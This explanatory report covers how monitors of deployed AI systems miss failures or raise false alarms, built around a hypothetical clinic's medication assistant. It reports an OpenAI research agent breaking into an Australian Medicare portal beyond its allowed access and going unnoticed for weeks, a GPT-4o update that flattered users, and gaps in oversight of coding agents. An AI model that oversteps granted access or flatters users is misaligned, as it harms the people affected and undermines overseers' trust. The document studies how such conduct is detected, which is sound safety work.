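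People who run machine-learning models complain about false alarms. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 practitioners with experience in fields such as finance, healthcare and online retail. One imagined being woken at midnight to look at drift and said, "if there is no drift, I am going to be mad". Another described an app that people used more at weekends and asked how a monitor could distinguish this regular change from a real problem. A third said an ideal monitoring system should not cause alert fatigue.

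These interviews show that the worry extends to AI monitoring, but they didn't measure how anyone responded to alerts. The sample was small, and the lead author worked for Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software. The practitioners mostly discussed changes in data and performance, which are harder to confirm than a broken rule in a single conversation.

The most direct evidence on reviewers of AI behaviour comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission before it acted. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

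Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like alert fatigue, but it could come from habituation or from a growing belief that the requests were safe. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command, so the testers who got it late may have differed from the rest.

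Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may have cared less because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic used the results to promote an automatic check that replaces most permission requests, so an independent replication would be valuable.

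In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests they haven't entirely stopped paying attention to the agent. They may judge, reasonably, that most individual commands are harmless and that a plan deserves more thought. But a user can reject a plan because it is inefficient or because the agent misunderstood the request, so the two figures can't be used to compare how well people notice danger. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they often decided whether to check further based on whether the result visibly worked, and that a failure could make them start checking carefully again.

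Two months before Anthropic published its experiment, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a tiring reviewer might affect safety. In the simulation, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after n reviews is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the number of reviews before the reviewer begins to tire. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, then gets two percentage points worse with each review, and levels off at 20% after 65 reviews. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer had to check all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer checked only the 64% that a language model had scored as riskiest, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions then received no review at all.

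Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation also assumes a perfect reviewer at the start, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early on. Turan knew of no earlier measurements of how reviewers of agent actions tire. Anthropic's figures are a rough start, but two data points are too few to show when people begin to tire or how they recover.

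There still seems to be no published study of the clinic's exact case, where people receive alerts from a detector that checks a deployed model against experts' expectations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider gap, since most research on AI oversight is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. Evidence about permission requests is an imperfect substitute because those requests appear for routine commands, while an alert means a detector has found something suspicious. People might therefore take alerts more seriously, at least until they learn that most are false.

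The number of alerts can also be much lower than in hospitals. The newsletter article *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents sent human reviewers about 1,000 conversations in roughly five months, or about seven a day. Many of these came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. Reviewers with so few alerts are unlikely to run out of time, but they could still learn to dismiss alerts if most were false.

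The clinic could measure the effect on its own staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether the person checking it notices them. The clinic could add two invented violations to the alert queue each day and compare how many the pharmacists caught on busy and quiet days, or before and after a change in how alerts look. At setting A, the invented violations would raise the share of correct alerts from about 8% to 10%, so the test might make the pharmacists slightly more attentive.

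## How failures are missed

The clinic can miss a bad answer because no expectation covers it, the detector measures the wrong thing, the score doesn't pass the threshold, the alert doesn't reach the duty pharmacist, or she doesn't respond.

| What goes wrong | Example at the clinic |
| --- | --- |
| No expectation covers the failure | The assistant recommends an unlicensed online pharmacy, and no rule mentions where patients buy their medicines |
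| The rule measures the wrong thing | A rule against overdoses checks the size of each dose and ignores how often the patient takes it |
| The score stays under the threshold | The LLM judge gives the "rat poison" conversation a score of 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5 |
| Something suppresses the alert | Software hides repeat alerts about a patient for a day, including one about a new and more dangerous answer |
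| Someone gets the alert and doesn't act | The pharmacist closes a correct alert unread |

Each of these problems needs a different fix. Lowering a threshold won't catch a failure that no rule covers, and adding a rule won't help if the pharmacist closes the alert. Real cases often involve more than one problem. The cases below concern two chatbots, a hospital's prediction model, a self-driving test car and an AI agent in training. None of them involved a detector built from experts' expectations, so they show how such failures happen but not how often.

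### A trait that no launch test covered

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI had tested the update on maths, coding and chat datasets, and had run safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Its own experts had talked to the model. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The results from the datasets and the A/B test looked good, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy.

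OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process. At the clinic, this would be like a rule in the staff handbook that nobody had added to the specification.

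The A/B test was also unlikely to reveal that the model had become too agreeable, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like agreement. It relied on the same sort of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had been partly trained on, and OpenAI believes that training on those ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

OpenAI noticed the problem soon after release. It watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began to restore the old version on Monday 28 April.

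A launch test for sycophancy would have been the right remedy, and OpenAI said it was adding one. But such a test only works for a trait somebody has already identified. To find other troubling traits, a company needs people who read outputs without a checklist, and a way to turn what bothers them into new expectations.

### Evaluations that did not measure what users noticed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some answers from the company's Claude models worse between August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when software sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could stop the model from choosing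 the most probable next word.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the degradation that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a coding test checks only whether the finished program works, a model that makes a strange error and then corrects it gets the same mark as one that makes no errors, even though the user saw the error.

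Anthropic also says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The fault was so rare that, by a rough calculation, average accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer. A drop that small is hard to detect, because chance alone typically moves the score by nearly two points on a 500-question test that a model usually gets 80% right.

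On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw nothing unusual. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Anthropic's privacy controls made the investigation harder because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

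An evaluation designed to distinguish a working installation from a broken one could have helped here, and Anthropic says it has since developed one. Running evaluations continuously on the live system could also have helped, because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect that live requests are going to the wrong server. A simple coded check would be enough to catch the stray characters, and Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

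### Many alerts and many misses

A detector can raise many false alarms and still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did both. The model came from Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems, and gave each patient a regularly updated score. It monitored patients rather than another AI, but the rates of false alarms and missed cases are calculated the same way.

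*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The sepsis model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Doctors recognised many of these patients without help, so the misses did not all lead to late treatment. But the model added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly.

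The missed patients had scores below 6, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have raised alerts for many more patients without sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so no threshold could have reliably separated patients with sepsis from those without it. The hospital needed a better score, and it could learn this by testing the model on its own patients.

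Epic revised the model in 2022 and, according to the health news site STAT, advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. Kamran and colleagues (2024) later studied the original version and found that it performed much better when they included scores from late in a patient's stay than when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Some of its apparent performance therefore probably came from signs that doctors were already treating the patient. A clinic could make a similar mistake by counting an alert as a success when it arrived after the patient had phoned to complain.

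### An alarm that the software held back

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

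| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

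Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

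By the time the delay began, the software would have had to brake harder than its design allowed to avoid the collision. It had already lost several seconds because it discarded an object's movement history whenever it reclassified the object, so it could not work out where the woman was heading. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross the road away from a crossing, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

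The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have left even an attentive person very little time to react.

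An earlier, independent warning might have saved the woman. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted a collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result could have been worse.

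After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available while its own software was driving. It also changed the software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when a collision was unavoidable.

Any rule that suppresses alerts should pass a test on known failures as well as known false alarms. The clinic could replay past violations with its suppression rules switched on and see which alerts disappear. It should also keep a record of every suppressed alert so a pharmacist can read a sample.

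### Warnings that people received but did not act on

OpenAI had one warning before it launched the GPT-4o update, when some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these comments, but it gave more weight to the positive results from users and launched it. It later called this the wrong decision.

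These comments came from human testers, not a detector, and OpenAI did weigh them against its metrics, so alert fatigue doesn't explain the outcome. The company has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. That could cause its own false alarms, since experienced testers will probably find something slightly odd about most new models. An easier first step would be to ask the uneasy testers for the ten conversations that bothered them most, and have others look for a pattern. If several of the ten showed the model praising a bad plan, the team could have written a test for that within a day.

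Anthropic's staff knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them with particular changes to the system. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link the jump to a server change made the same day, because such changes were routine. An engineer who gets an alert needs to see what has changed recently, including changes that nobody expected to matter. At the clinic, every alert could include a list of the past week's edits to the assistant, the judge and the surrounding software.

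### A breach that came to light two months later

A failure that is eventually found also counts as missed until someone acts on it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in training and evaluation, so the agent was not a deployed model in the sense used here, although it was acting on a real website.

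Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

- **19 June:** The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs.
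- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** The agency's security staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** They confirm the weakness, rate its impact as low, and take the portal offline.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. But nearly eight weeks passed between the breach and the date by which OpenAI had documented it, and another four before it emailed the agency. The email then sat in an inbox for almost 36 hours. That last delay is the easiest to fix, because an organisation can send reports of a break-in to whoever is on call instead of to an inbox that staff check once a day.

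The Australian side had not detected the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

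Less is known about OpenAI's own monitoring at the time. By March 2026, the company was already using the monitor mentioned earlier on its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that this monitor covered standard internal deployments and read each session only after it ended. It is unclear whether it also covered training and evaluation runs such as the one in June.

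Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The change suggests that no such alarm covered the June run, but a monitor could also have scored the run too low, or someone could have overlooked an alert. The public accounts don't show which happened.

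Whatever the cause, a check on each action would have suited this failure better than a review afterwards. The clinic's entry on patient records uses this kind of check, and a similar rule could have stopped the agent from sending commands to a site where it was only allowed to read public pages. But such a rule depends on detecting the forbidden action, which is harder on the open web than in one clinic's database.

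Searching for incidents that were missed is expensive. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age, and it has notified more than 100 organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public* reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. However, a search by software can overlook the same incidents that the original monitor missed.

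### Why misses are harder to count than false alarms

The clinic's false alarms arrive in the pharmacist's queue, while most misses are in conversations that nobody reads.

User complaints reveal only some failures. Users may enjoy sycophancy and so not report it. Complaints about real problems are also mixed with ordinary grumbling, which is why Anthropic could not at first distinguish the early reports from normal variation.

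The people who adjust a detector see every day how much time false alarms waste, but they rarely see a miss. This imbalance can mislead them, because if they judge the detector by the errors they see, nearly all the evidence will favour making it less sensitive.

### Estimating misses from a random sample

The clinic can estimate its misses by having pharmacists read a random sample of the conversations that raised no alert. If N conversations raised no alert, and a pharmacist reads n of them and finds k violations, the estimated number of misses is

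M = N × k / n.

If the detector also raised C correct alerts in the same period, its estimated sensitivity is C / (C + M).

Setting B from the earlier example catches seven of the ten violations a day. Over 30 days, it raises 210 correct alerts, misses 90 violations, and leaves about 300,000 conversations without an alert. The clinic knows the 210 and the 300,000 but not the 90. If a pharmacist reads a random 3,000 of the conversations without an alert and finds two violations, the estimate is 300,000 × 2 / 3,000, or 200 misses. The estimated sensitivity is then 210 / 410, or 51%, while the true figure is 70%.

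An estimate based on two violations is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 720 misses, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 23% and 90%. There is also about a two in five chance that she would find no violations. In that case, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the miss rate at approximately 3/n, with 95% confidence, where n is the number of conversations she read. For 3,000 conversations in a month, that limit is 0.1%, or 300 misses, so finding nothing would still be compatible with a detector that misses more than half of all violations.

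Reviewing 3,000 conversations at three minutes each takes 150 hours. If pharmacists kept up this rate of 100 a day for a year, they would find about 11 misses, enough to estimate the total to within roughly a factor of two. But the assistant and the detector would probably change during the year, so the estimate would average over several versions and might not describe any of them well.

The clinic can use the same hours better by reading more of the conversations where misses are likely. Suppose 15,000 of the month's 300,000 unflagged conversations either mention a blood thinner or scored just under the threshold, and these contain 80 of the 90 misses. A pharmacist who read 1,500 of them at random would find about eight misses, each representing ten in the group. She could spend the other half of her time on a random 1,500 of the remaining 285,000 conversations. She would probably find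 no misses there, and the clinic could conclude only that this group contained fewer than about 570. The clinic would then have a fairly good estimate of the failures it already knew to look for, but would still know little about the rest.

The estimate also depends on what the pharmacist looks for. If she checks only the written rules, she will find violations that the detector overlooked but not failures that no rule covers. She should therefore mark every answer she considers unacceptable and separately count those that break no existing rule, since they call for new expectations rather than a better detector. She will miss some violations herself, especially after hundreds of good answers in a row. The clinic can estimate how many by adding a few invented violations to the sample. If she catches 80% of them, the clinic can divide its estimate of the detector's misses by 0.8, provided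 the invented violations are about as hard to spot as real ones.

A failure can also be missed when a pharmacist wrongly dismisses a correct alert. Sampling unflagged conversations won't find these cases, so a second pharmacist has to reread closed alerts without seeing the first one's verdict. Setting B raises only about 510 alerts a month, so rereading them all would take around 25 hours, far less than searching unflagged conversations for misses.

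## Choosing how sensitive the alarms should be

If the clinic lowers its detector's threshold, it catches more violations but also gets more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and on how many alerts the pharmacists have time to read.

### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

Let p be the probability that a conversation contains a violation, M the cost of a miss, and F the cost of a false alarm. Without an alert, the expected cost is p × M. With an alert, it is (1 − p) × F. An alert is therefore worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

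p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a pharmacist costs the clinic $60 an hour and needs three minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so F is $3. Suppose also that one in 100 patients who get a dangerous answer comes to serious harm, which the clinic values at $60,000. The expected harm from one dangerous answer is then $600. If a phone call from the pharmacist prevents half of it, a miss costs $300 in avoidable harm. The clinic should raise an alert when p is above 3 / 303, or about 1%.

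At that limit, 99% of the weakest alerts still worth raising would be false. Stronger alerts are more likely to be correct.

We can choose between the two settings from the earlier example in the same way. Setting A raises 109 alerts a day, of which nine are correct, and setting B raises 17, of which seven are correct. Moving from B to A adds two correct alerts and 90 false alarms a day, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 45 times as bad as a false alarm. In this example a miss is 100 times as bad, so A is the better choice.

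All these amounts are invented, and the calculation ignores the time pharmacists spend on correct alerts. It also treats all misses as equally serious, although approving ibuprofen for someone on warfarin is worse than leaving out a warning about alcohol, so the clinic would need a separate threshold for each rule. Finally, it assumes that the score is a real probability, but an LLM judge's score of 0.4 may not mean that 40% of conversations with that score are violations. The clinic can only find out by having pharmacists label a sample of conversations at each score.

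The least realistic assumption is that the pharmacist reads every alert, and reads the hundredth as carefully as the first.

### When there is time for only 50 alerts

Reviewing the 109 alerts from setting A takes almost five and a half hours at three minutes each. Suppose the pharmacist has two and a half hours, enough for 50 alerts. If she picks them at random, she will find about four of the nine violations that raised an alert. At setting B, she could read all 17 alerts and find seven violations. The table uses the costs from the example, rounded to the nearest $100.

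| What the pharmacist reads | Violations she finds | False alarms she reads | Violations she doesn't find | Cost per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting A, all 109 alerts | 9 | 100 | 1 | $600 |
| Setting B, all 17 alerts | 7 | 10 | 3 | $900 |
| Setting A, 50 alerts at random | 4.1 | 45.9 | 5.9 | $1,900 |
| Setting A, the 50 with the highest scores | 7.7 | 42.3 | 2.3 | $800 |

With limited time and no ranking, setting A, the more sensitive one, finds fewer violations than setting B and costs twice as much. The last row shows how ranking can remove this disadvantage, assuming that A and B are two thresholds on the same score. The 17 alerts from setting B are then the top 17 on setting A's list, and the pharmacist has time to review 33 more. Even if the remaining 92 alerts are in random order, she will find 0.7 of the two extra violations on average.

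In the third row, the pharmacist acts on fewer than half of the correct alerts, only because she runs out of time to open the others. This would look like alert fatigue in the clinic's records, but in this example she reads every alert she opens with full attention. Ranking the alerts would therefore help her, while more training or a louder alert wouldn't.

But ranking doesn't remove the other causes of fatigue. About 85% of the alerts in the last row are still false, compared with 59% at setting B. If the extra false alarms made the pharmacist overlook one in ten of the correct alerts she opened, she would find slightly fewer violations than at setting B.

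A fixed-length list can also leave correct alerts unread on days with many violations. If an update to the assistant caused 100 violations in one day, setting A would raise about 90 correct alerts, and at least 40 would go unread. The clinic should therefore treat an unusually long queue as an urgent alert.

### How well scores rank alerts

*Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Valko, 2011) reports a 2009 test of alert ranking with doctors. The alerts were about hospital clinicians' decisions, not an AI's output. Valko and his colleagues trained models on the records of heart surgery patients. The models learned which laboratory tests and medicines these patients usually received, and gave higher scores to decisions that were more unusual for a patient's condition.

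The researchers selected 222 alerts across the range of scores. They divided 15 physicians into five groups of three, and each group judged whether its alerts were clinically useful. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three physicians thought so. The share of useful alerts rose from 19% among those with the lowest scores to 72% among those with the highest.

The trend is clear, but the ranking was far from reliable. The AUROC was only 0.64, compared with 0.5 for chance. If the clinic's detector ranked the alerts at setting A no better than that, and the scores followed bell curves, the top 50 would contain about six of the nine correct alerts. That is more than the four in a random 50, but fewer than the seven from setting B.

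The physicians often disagreed, which makes it harder for any score to match their verdicts. Agreement within the groups, measured by kappa, was between 0.32 and 0.56, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers deliberately chose more of the unusual cases, so the share of useful alerts (121 of 222) doesn't show what a hospital would see in daily use.

Scores from different rules may not be comparable either. In Valko's data, the scores for one kind of order ran from 0.1 to 0.9, and for another only from 0.25 to 0.61, so a score of 0.6 was ordinary for the first kind but extreme for the second. Rescaling each range to run from 0 to 1 improved the ranking. But rescaling doesn't account for how serious each violation is, and Valko points out that forgetting an antibiotic can be more serious than forgetting a vitamin. The clinic should rank its alerts by p × M,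 the probability of a violation multiplied by the harm from missing it. A 2% chance of a fatal overdose would then rank above a 40% chance of a missing warning about alcohol.

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, used at the French electricity company EDF, that ranks problems in electricity forecasts. Every day EDF produces thousands of forecasts for the next 24 hours, too many for its experts to check. The system compares each forecast with about three years of history, scores how abnormal it is, and emails the experts a short report with only the highest-ranked cases.

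On EDF's main set of labelled days, about 5% of which were anomalies, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.84. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.05. On a set of thermal power plant data with only 12 anomalies, the figure was 0.56. According to Vautier and colleagues, the ranking greatly reduced alert fatigue and helped experts decide faster what to look at. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy tests because it rests on what the experts reported, with no figures for how many anomalies they caught before and after.

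When a report is short, nobody sees a real problem that ranks just below the cutoff. The clinic could have pharmacists read a few random alerts from below the cutoff each day to estimate how many violations the report misses.

### Grouping related alerts

If the assistant gives the same wrong dose to 30 patients, one alert about all 30 is easier to deal with than 30 separate alerts. Hospitals group cases this way to find outbreaks of infection. *Implementation of an automated cluster alert system into the routine work* describes a system at a university hospital in which each alert covers a cluster of bacterial samples. During part of 2019, doctors assessed the relevance of 906 of 924 alerts and judged 65% of the 906 not relevant, so grouping alone did not get rid of false alarms.

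About 47% of the alerts from intensive care units were relevant, compared with 28% of those from other wards, so it would be reasonable to read the intensive care alerts first. But a hospital that switched off the others would lose about half of the relevant alerts, because other wards produce many more alerts.

Grouping can also hide a violation among false alarms. Suppose the clinic's software combines 20 alerts about the same painkiller, and only one of them is correct. A pharmacist who opens one conversation at random has a 95% chance of picking a false alarm, and will miss the violation if they then close the group. Grouping is safer when the alerts share a cause, such as the same wrong sentence in every answer, than when they only share a topic.

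### Filtering with domain knowledge

Microsoft's engineers had a similar problem with the software that monitored Skype and Teams for faults such as dropped calls. It produced hundreds of alerts a month, many of them caused by changes in who was calling. For example, if more calls come from a region with poor internet connections, more calls will drop even though Skype and Teams are working as before. *Lumos* (Pool, Beyrami and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter for these alerts.

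The engineers first list features of the callers that they don't expect to change, such as country and type of device. When an alert arrives, the filter compares the calls from that day with calls from the same weekday in the previous four weeks. If the mix of callers has changed, the filter selects calls from both periods so that the two mixes match, and compares the rate of dropped calls again. If the difference is no longer statistically significant, the filter classes the alert as a false alarm.

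Over four months, the filter removed between 89% and 98% of alerts, depending on the metric, and kept alerts for all of the roughly 100 known incidents. But engineers had found those incidents by other means, so the test shows little about problems that nobody had noticed. Pool and colleagues describe a faulty device that both the original detector and the filter missed. It affected calls through a few telephone companies, and those calls were too few to push the overall figures outside their normal range.

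The clinic would have to be careful with this method, because a change in which patients use the assistant can cause real harm. Suppose the assistant makes more mistakes in Polish than in English, and more Polish speakers begin to use it. The rise in errors would disappear once the filter matched the languages, and the method would count the alert as false. The clinic's Polish-speaking patients would still be getting bad advice, even though Microsoft's engineers could reasonably say that their software had not got worse.

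Domain knowledge can also improve a rule directly. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a review of alerts for pharmacists, describes a system that warned about medicines for patients with weak kidneys. The share of false alerts fell from 32% to 0.5% within a year after the system's designers gave each drug its own cut-off for kidney function. Researchers stopped another trial in the review early after its alerts wrongly identified patients as pregnant and medicines as unsafe in pregnancy. More specific cut-offs need correct data about each patient, and a wrong cut-off for one drug can cause missed warnings that affect only the people who take it.

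Another common filter holds back an alarm until the problem has lasted for a set time. Uber's test car used a one-second version. *Heart Failure Alert Duration and Time at Risk of Heart Failure* reports a much longer one, for patients whose risk of heart failure was regularly estimated using data from their implanted heart devices. The researchers counted a moderate-risk alert only if it lasted more than 15 days, but counted high-risk alerts at once. This removed 55 of 166 alarms, nearly all of them false. However, misses rose from one to four, and sensitivity fell from 96% to 87%.

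The filter therefore avoided about 17 false alarms for each extra miss. That is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. At the clinic's ratio of 100, the filter would do more harm than good.

### Different responses to different alerts

A company has more options than raising an alert or doing nothing. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of responses to dangerous behaviour discovered in an advanced AI model after release. A company can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a feature or filter its outputs, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper recommends deciding in advance what would trigger each response and who has the authority to order it.

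In one of the framework's scenarios, criminals misuse a model after the company has raised the hourly limit on user requests. The company restores the old limit, but exempts customers such as emergency services, for whom an interruption could be dangerous. The framework is a proposal, based partly on practice in cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how effective graded responses are. Exempt customers also still face the original problem, and they may be the ones a wrong answer would harm most.

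The clinic's equivalents might be a phone call to one patient, a block on answers about one medicine, and a complete shutdown. The clinic could also reserve interruptions for the worst alerts. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a system of drug alerts with several levels, in which doctors had to respond only to alerts at the first level. If a doctor overrode one of these alerts, it appeared again with every later prescription, including refills. This gives the doctor another chance to correct a mistake, but clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study tended to reject repeated alerts of this kind.

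Grading alerts can greatly shrink the urgent queue. *Effectiveness and Medicoeconomic Evaluation of Home Monitoring of Patients With Mild COVID-19* reports on a French programme that gave high priority to 9.6% of 285,496 alerts from patients at home. But the alerts depended on questionnaires, so the programme could not prioritise the roughly 15% of its 60,073 patients who never completed one, however ill they became.

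Graded alerts can cause misses when the grade is wrong. If the clinic's software mistakes a patient's chest pain for heartburn, staff may not read a correct alert until the next day, when it is too late to help.

### Learning from the reviewers' verdicts

Each time a pharmacist confirms or dismisses an alert, the clinic gets a labelled example it could use to adjust the detector. EDF does this with its daily reports. A new power plant starts with a general model, the experts accept or reject what the model flags, and engineers use these verdicts to retrain it for that plant.

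The verdicts cover only the alerts that somebody read. They can be used to train a detector to raise fewer false alarms, but they give no information about violations that never raised an alert. Vautier and colleagues warn of a related problem with the past labels they used to choose their system's inputs. Such labels favour the kinds of anomaly that people have already seen, and may give too much weight to common anomalies and too little to rare but critical ones.

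A run of false alarms can also easily lead people or software to disable a rule that catches rare violations. Suppose 2% of the alerts from one of the clinic's rules are correct, which is above the 1% limit in the earlier example. There is still a 30% chance that the first 60 alerts will all be false. An engineer who saw 60 dismissals in a row might well switch the rule off, and so might software that learned from them. If a tired pharmacist had also dismissed a correct alert by mistake, the detector would learn to ignore real violations.

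The clinic can reduce this risk by requiring a pharmacist to approve any change that would make a critical rule less sensitive. It should also train on the violations it finds in its random samples of unflagged conversations.

### Acting without a reviewer

If software blocks suspicious answers automatically, the limit on reading time no longer matters, but each false alarm deprives a patient of a good answer.

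Suppose the clinic values that loss at $27, and that blocking a dangerous answer prevents all of the expected $600 of harm instead of half. Compared with an ordinary alert, blocking saves another $300 when the answer is dangerous and costs another $27 when it isn't. Blocking is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above 27 / 327, or about 8%. Blocking every answer flagged at setting A would roughly break even, since about 8% of those alerts are correct. Blocking only those flagged at setting B would save about $1,800 a day. The clinic could send a pharmacist any answer with a violation probability above 1%, and also block those above 8%.

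Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for a monitor that acts on its own:

- **Safety gain** is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- **Residual hazard** is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect model.
- **Availability cost** is how much useful work the system loses because of the monitor.

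The first two add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. All three are averages over a set of test cases, and someone has to decide how to score safety and useful work in each case. Guerin and colleagues show that this decision can completely change the result.

One experiment simulated a car with an AI that detects pedestrians. A monitor stopped the car if the camera image had too little contrast or if an object appeared in a way that made no sense. The experiment consisted of 53 runs of a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, with disturbances such as smoke or sun glare. The table shows the results under two scoring methods.

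| What the researchers scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in detecting pedestrians | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

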